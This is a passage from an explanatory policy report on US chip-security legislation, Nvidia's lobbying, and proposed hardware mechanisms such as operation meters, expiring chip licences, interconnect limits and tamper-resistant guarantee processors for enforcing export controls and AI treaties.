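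### What changed the outcome

The House committee approved the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act by huge margins months before the scandal around Huang, so the scandal did not create support for the bills. The Supermicro indictment probably helped the Chip Security Act through committee, though the timing alone cannot show how many members would have voted for it anyway. Support from companies that track shipments may have helped counter claims that tracking was impractical, but those companies also stood to gain business.

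The final negotiations were a harder test, and the GAIN AI Act had failed at that stage in 2025 despite support from both parties. The scandal probably helped a great deal here. Foster said it had increased his colleagues' support, and Scott endorsed the bills on the morning he was due to question Huang on television. A senator who removed the chip measures that week would have seemed to be protecting Nvidia.

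The White House had also become a less reliable ally for Nvidia on these measures. Trump helped Huang return as chief executive, but he has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, the main target of the AI Overwatch Act. His administration had already restricted remote access in November, and its AI Action Plan had recommended work on location verification. The GAIN AI Act, by contrast, would have interfered with chip sales that Trump wanted to allow. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI described what looked to him like a bargain, in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips. There is no public evidence of such a deal.

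The election may have helped too. Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised to investigate Nvidia, so Republican leaders had reason to agree on a bill while they could still shape it. Nvidia's 30 November announcement looks more like a response to this pressure than a cause of the agreement, because Johnson and Jeffries had already backed chip restrictions. Without the scandal, the Chip Security Act might well have passed anyway, perhaps a year later. The AI Overwatch Act would have been harder to pass, because it takes away sales that Nvidia has fought to keep.

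Nvidia's resistance still affected the result. If the August 2025 amendment had become law that December, its one-year deadline would fall now. Under the June 2026 timetable, a law signed this month would require basic checks by December 2027. Smugglers could move another 233,000 chips in that year, at Epoch AI's estimated rate. Lobbying can't be blamed for the whole delay, since most bills introduced in Congress never become law.

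Much of the remaining argument will take place inside the Commerce Department. If the final law keeps the June timetable, the department will have to recommend mechanisms by about July 2027 and propose rules by September. Nvidia has lobbied the department before. According to Semafor's sources, in January 2026 Teter told officials drafting conditions for H200 sales that Trump wanted the work to "go fast" and that a requirement to identify cloud customers was a deal-killer. BIS replied that agencies routinely discuss licence conditions with companies.

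Nvidia will find it harder to argue that pings are impossible. The June text limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law, and by then Nvidia will be requiring some of its customers to use one. Nvidia could still argue that its large American customers should be allowed to certify their own chips, or that annual inspections are enough everywhere else.

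## Chips that meter, license or limit their own use

A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is computing, and it cannot stop the chip from working. Researchers have designed four kinds of control that would go further. A chip could count its own operations, stop working when its licence runs out, block connections that would make it part of a large cluster, or run under the supervision of a second processor in a sealed case. Commercial products already contain parts of all four, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a version that would withstand an owner determined to defeat it.

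### Counting operations

Governments rely on developers to report how much compute they use, and a meter in each chip would let officials check those reports. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a chip that counts some measure of its activity in a protected area that the owner's software cannot change. The chip signs the count in the same way as a reply to a location check, so the regulator knows which chip it came from. The regulator can then add up the counts from a cluster and compare the total with a threshold.

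It is not settled what the chip should count. Clock cycles are easy to record and fairly hard to falsify, but a chip's clock keeps running while the chip waits for data. If chips work at 40% of their peak, as in the earlier examples, a meter that treated every cycle as fully used would record 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for a run that used 10^26. Counting operations on decimal numbers would be more accurate, but a developer could evade such a meter by moving some of the work to whole numbers. Tracking several measures would reduce both problems.

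Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, which are meant to help engineers find faults. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter because firmware can access them. Even a perfect meter would miss chips that the developer left out of its report, so the regulator would also need a register of chips.

### Licences that run out

If a chip needed an operating licence to keep working, a regulator could stop the chip as well as measure its use. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, in which customers must buy licences to unlock some functions of a processor.

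Take the training run from the earlier example, in which 29,000 chips perform about 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A regulator could license it in instalments:

1. The regulator writes a licence for each chip. It contains the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of 10^21 operations, and the regulator signs it with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer stored in memory nobody can rewrite. This stops the owner from forging a licence.
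3. The chip checks that the identity number is its own and that the serial number is higher than the last one it accepted. The owner therefore can't copy a licence to another chip or use it twice.
4. The chip counts down as it works. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the allowance lasts about 29 days.
5. At zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence. In one design that Ansari describes, it would fall to 1% of its normal performance.

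A licence is a small file, so an operator could carry it by hand into a data centre that isn't connected to the internet. Each chip in the example needs four licences to finish the run. The regulator would see 29,000 chips using up their allowances every month, and could tell that their owner had enough compute for a frontier model.

Licence requests would not show whether a chip owner had trained a large model, because a company that trained a hundred small models or only answered customers' questions could make the same requests. The licences also would not show what data the company used or what the model could do. They would cap the size of any training run, which is useful if the cap is low but much less useful if the company has a good reason to need many chips.

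Refusing a renewal would also take time to work. If the regulator changed its mind just after renewing all 29,000 licences, the chips could still perform 2.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly three times the EU's threshold. Daily licences would cut that to about 10^24 operations, but the regulator would have to issue 2.9 million of them over the run, and a one-day failure at its office could halt the whole cluster.

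The check must also be hard to bypass. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that would spread the check over thousands of tiny circuits, each controlling something the chip needs, so that disabling one would not be enough to bypass it. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small circuits have room for defences against physical attack, and nobody has manufactured the design yet.

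### Foster's plan

Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, wanted chip licences from the start. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that he aimed to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up, and that the second aim was technically harder. The bill only called for a study of such measures. In November 2026, according to Infobae, Foster said he would propose a stricter law the following year, requiring every advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting.

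In the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster outlined a licence that expires after a set time instead of a set number of operations. The owner would renew it every six months or so. At each startup, the chip would check the licence against a trusted timer and would not run if the licence had expired. This is simpler than metering, because Nvidia's modules already contain such a timer.

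At the rate used above, 29,000 chips smuggled the day after renewal could perform 1.8 × 10^26 operations in the six months before their licences expired, more than enough for the example run. If the chips checked their licences only at start-up, they could keep running after expiry until someone switched them off. The plan would do more to deter ordinary smuggling, because a chip that will work for only six months of a five-year life has lost nine-tenths of its working time, and few buyers would pay a smuggler's premium for it.

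These controls depend on a start-up check that nobody can bypass. Foster found Nvidia's public documents unclear about whether a debugging mode skips the check, and said exported chips must not have one that does.

Foster would also divide the key that signs licences among the countries that control the chip supply chain. With six countries, any four might be able to issue a licence. Blocking one would take three countries, so the United States could not cut off a buyer alone, and four others could license a buyer over its objections. Republicans who supported the Chip Security Act as a measure against China may not like that, and Foster would need some of their votes in the Senate.

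### Limits on links between chips

Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a finished model can run on a small group of chips that sends out little but text. Limiting the speed of connections between groups could therefore block large training runs without affecting other uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else.

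Limiting how fast a group of chips can send data out could hinder the training of large models while still letting the group serve users. Suppose the limit is 1 gigabyte a second, a figure from a proposal made during a BIS consultation. In ordinary training of a model with 400 billion parameters, each group must share an adjustment to every parameter after every step. At two bytes per adjustment, that is 800 gigabytes, which would take over 13 minutes to send. A 100-day run with a million steps allows less than nine seconds per step. By contrast, a group answering 10,000 users at 50 tokens a second each would send only about 2 megabytes a second.

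The limit could be fixed at the factory or adjustable. With a fixed limit, each chip would connect at high speed only to the chips it left the factory with, which would make a broken one awkward to replace. With an adjustable limit, each chip would check the identity of its neighbours and enforce a maximum that only the regulator could change. Encrypting the traffic between chips would help enforce the limit, because a chip without the right key could not read the data. The H100 can already encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, but encrypting its fast links to other chips would probably require new hardware.

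Newer training methods threaten the whole approach because they exchange data less often. Ansari notes that one project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes, long enough to send 800 gigabytes at the limit above. A lower limit of 10 megabytes a second would stretch each exchange to 22 hours and still leave room for the 10,000 users, but researchers keep reducing the amount of data that training needs to exchange. By the time of Ansari's review, start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. That is far below the frontier, so it is not yet clear how well these methods work for the largest models.

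Cheating may also be easier than with licences. A smuggler with 10,000 licensed chips has to defeat the check on every one, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised chips might be enough to pass data between groups that are supposed to be separate.

The US government briefly considered a version of this control. A draft rule would have let foreign buyers purchase fewer than 1,000 chips without a licence if the seller monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from joining a cluster, according to The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports, including requiring US investments*. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. Software is the easiest way to impose such a limit on an honest buyer, but a dishonest one might remove it with little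 effort.

### A guarantee processor

The most ambitious design is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. It puts a second processor, called a guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world, and seals both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the AI chip's instructions and all data that enters or leaves. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the guarantee processor erases its secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

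Because the guarantee processor runs software, one device could do the work of all the other mechanisms. It could count operations, require a licence or refuse connections to unapproved chips. It could also help a developer prove claims about a model without handing the model over. The developer would declare the code and data for a training run, and the guarantee processor would compare them with what the chip did. It would then sign a statement giving the amount of compute and a digital fingerprint of the data. If such statements covered every hour of a chip's time, they would also show that the chip had done nothing else.

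FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and say strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a second processor. The enclosure would also make cooling and repairs harder. If one enclosure in 10,000 gave a false alarm each month, a cluster of 29,000 chips would have about three false alarms a month. Replacing three chips would cost only about $90,000, but each alarm could interrupt the training run.

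### How ready are they?

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. Most of the deployable ones are administrative measures or ways to monitor chips from outside, such as cloud billing records, power meters, inspections and export controls. Operation counters, off-switches and FlexHEG still need research. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

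Four of the six items on Ansari's core list for a treaty need research: operation counters, FlexHEG, off-switches and ways to prove how a developer trained a model. The other two are inspections, which governments could begin now, and controls on the chip supply chain, which partly exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts more emphasis on inspections, arguing that governments willing to admit inspectors can often do without the advanced technology. Ansari's ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than that work shows.

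The two studies differ most on links between chips. Ansari rates limits built into the chip as speculative, while the treaty study describes bandwidth limits as especially promising and achievable with minor changes to existing technology. Much of this difference comes from the treaty study's assumption that inspectors can enter the data centre and monitor the equipment. Ansari also rates limits imposed from outside the chip as achievable fairly soon. O'Gara and colleagues think future chips may include the necessary encryption anyway, but they list the best place to enforce a limit as an open question.

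The treaty study is again more optimistic about FlexHEG. It estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites a slower timetable of up to eight years from the start of development to widespread use. Both estimates could be right, since going from a tested prototype to millions of secure devices could take years. Fitting the device to existing chips would matter a great deal because manufacturers ship millions of chips without it every year.

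O'Gara and colleagues are somewhat more encouraging than Ansari about licences, because computers already check signed software at startup. But they call research on licences for AI chips "nascent". Ansari accepts that a licence good enough for commercial use could come much sooner than one that could withstand a hostile state. None of the three studies reports a working device that has survived serious physical attack.

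Ansari also estimates that governments' power to demand these features could fade by about 2032 if China builds up its own chip industry quickly and distributed training improves. A more optimistic estimate is 2036. On the timetable Ansari cites, mechanisms begun now could arrive too late.

### Checking a treaty

If the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would first have to find each side's chips. They would then have to confirm that no data centre had enough unexplained chip time for a forbidden run.

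A data centre with 29,000 chips has 69.6 million chip-hours in 100 days. If its owner can account for 65 million of them, the remaining 4.6 million could provide about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the limit. But ten data centres with the same number of unaccounted chip-hours could provide about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would therefore need to add up the unaccounted chip-hours across the country, particularly as it becomes easier to split training between sites.

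Inspectors would also have to check that the owner's account was true. The developer could save copies of the model's weights during training, and inspectors could then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether they got the same weights. They would need computers that both governments trusted not to leak the model, and nobody has built such a facility. Existing methods for proving how a model was trained are also not yet provably secure against a developer that fakes its records.

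American law could force Nvidia to put meters in the chips it sells to China, but it couldn't force Huawei to put them in its own chips. A treaty would therefore have to require China either to build equivalent devices and let Americans examine them, or to admit inspectors. Because inspectors could look for damage, the chips would only have to show signs of tampering, as the seals used by nuclear inspectors do, rather than make it impossible.

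### Who would have to cooperate?

The studies say more about engineering than about who would pay, so much of this table is inferred from how each mechanism works.

| Mechanism | Cooperation needed from | Who would pay | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation counter | Chip designer; cloud companies that pass on the readings | Designer, and developers that must report | Regulators; developers that want to prove they obey a rule |
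| Operating licence | Designer; manufacturer that installs the keys; governments that issue licences | Designer, and buyers that risk an interruption | Governments fighting smuggling; designers, if they can sell to more countries |
| Limits on links | Designers of chips and network equipment; data-centre operators | Buyers, who get a less flexible product | Chipmakers selling to less trusted buyers; frontier developers, who would face fewer rivals |
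| FlexHEG | Designer; maker of the enclosure; operators; both governments in a treaty | Designer and operators, perhaps with public money | Treaty partners; developers that want to protect their models |

Every mechanism depends on the chip designer, which is usually Nvidia. TSMC makes the chips to its customers' specifications. Nvidia would bear much of the development cost and some risk to its reputation, while much of the benefit would go to governments. It therefore has little reason to act unless someone compels it to or gives it an incentive.

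### What might persuade chipmakers

Governments can reward chipmakers for adding these controls by making it easier to export their chips. In October 2023 BIS invited ideas for exempting chips from export controls if they had built-in limits on training. In January 2024 CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department promise in advance to give companies better access to foreign markets if they added specified security features. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) suggested, for example, that for buyers in countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, officials would normally approve chips that could verify their location and normally refuse chips that could not. Officials could later extend the policy to licences and limits on links between chips.

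BIS could promise to make export licences easier to get for chips that measure their own use. This would cost the taxpayer nothing, and officials have had more to offer since the November 2026 rule on remote access required licences for more exports. However, a meter would not show which customer had used a chip, so officials would still need the cloud company's records.

Chips take years to design, but export policy can change in months. The US government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with it, and dropped the March 2026 draft about two weeks after announcing that it was under review. A chipmaker would be foolish to redesign its products for a reward that the next official might cancel, so a promise written into law would be a stronger incentive.

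Public research money would do little to persuade Nvidia, because a $500 million programme would equal less than ten hours of its revenue. Such funding could still support work that chipmakers have less reason to do, such as university research on enclosures or prizes for finding flaws in existing chips. CNAS suggests several possible funders, including the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

Shared standards could also help, because if every chipmaker had to meet the same standard, Nvidia would not lose customers to AMD by adding controls first. The US government already has a standard, FIPS 140-3, with four levels of security for processors that handle secret keys. The industry also has Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that checks its software. Foreign buyers could examine an open design for hidden functions, but they would still have to trust the factory to follow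 it.

AI developers already want some of this technology because they worry about theft of their model weights, which encrypted links and tamper-resistant cases would protect. CNAS argues that research on chip security is therefore useful both for protecting weights and for regulating chips. That is true of encryption, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that ordinary chip security protects the user from an attacker, while a licence or a meter has to treat the user as a possible attacker. Developers may pay for protection against theft, but few will pay extra for a chip that can stop working on a regulator's orders.

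Chipmakers might also find the controls useful. Nvidia sells cheaper graphics cards for gaming, and some customers have connected large numbers of them to train AI models, in breach of its terms of service. A limit on links between gaming cards would push those customers towards Nvidia's more expensive chips. It might also help Nvidia persuade officials to leave gaming cards out of export controls.

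### Abuse, security and lost sales

Whoever issues licences could threaten to cut off a country's computing power. CNAS replies that a licence need not give anyone the ability to shut chips down at will, and it does not recommend one that would. This distinction matters less than it seems, because a government can still disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence once the current one expires. Six months' notice would at least give a country time to negotiate or find other suppliers.

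Dividing the signing key, as Foster proposes, would protect countries better, because no government could refuse a renewal on its own. But it would not help a country that several key-holders disliked. Ansari also notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Governments could also misuse the system at home by denying licences to critics or setting conditions that only the largest companies could meet.

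Nvidia's warning about kill switches applies much more strongly to licences than to location checks, because a licence can stop a chip from working. Still, an expiring licence is less dangerous than a remote shutdown command. A thief who stole the signing key could keep smuggled chips running but could not directly turn off anyone else's, with one exception in the scheme described above. If the thief delivered a false licence with a very high serial number to someone's chip, the chip would reject genuine ones. An attack on the licensing office could also stop renewals, which is another reason to avoid very short licences.

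How strong a chip's protection must be depends on who is attacking it. Ansari expects companies that merely want to avoid a rule to look for flaws in software, and existing security features can stop much of this. A well-funded criminal group might extract a key by measuring a chip's power consumption. A state laboratory could rewire a chip's circuits, but rewiring thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. A state could do more damage by planting a flaw in the design or at the factory, because every chip in the production run would then have it.

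Chipmakers fear losing foreign customers over licences, as they do over location checks, and supporters again reply that officials would allow more exports. The fear is more serious for licences because the technology will not be widespread until the 2030s, when Huawei or another rival may be able to offer comparable chips that don't need a licence.

### From smuggling to training at home

Chips that can disable themselves in China could also do so in the United States. CNAS's January 2024 proposal would put a security module in all high-performance data-centre chips, though CNAS notes that governments need not use the features straight away. Foster has openly suggested that licence renewal would give officials leverage if an American developer, such as one of Elon Musk's companies, stopped reporting what it was doing.

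Chip controls aimed at smuggling mainly burden chipmakers and foreign cloud companies, whereas a domestic licence would affect OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the American data centres that serve them. One day without a licence would waste about $110 million of Anthropic's compute spending, not counting lost sales. Anthropic's support for a domestic licence would therefore be much better evidence of its sincerity than its support for export controls. Unless American developers bought fewer chips as a result, Nvidia might mind a domestic licence less than the original anti-smuggling rule, because it would already have designed the chips.

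The case for licences is also weaker within the United States. American officials can fine a company in California, inspect its data centres or take it to court, but they can do none of this to a smuggler in China. The company's cloud provider can also cut it off without any special hardware. A domestic licence would allow faster enforcement and give some protection against false reports, but it would still not distinguish a dangerous training run from a harmless one.

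Congress could include a ban on domestic use of the controls in any law on exported chips. That would reassure developers for a while, but a later Congress could repeal the ban, and the hardware would already be in the chips.
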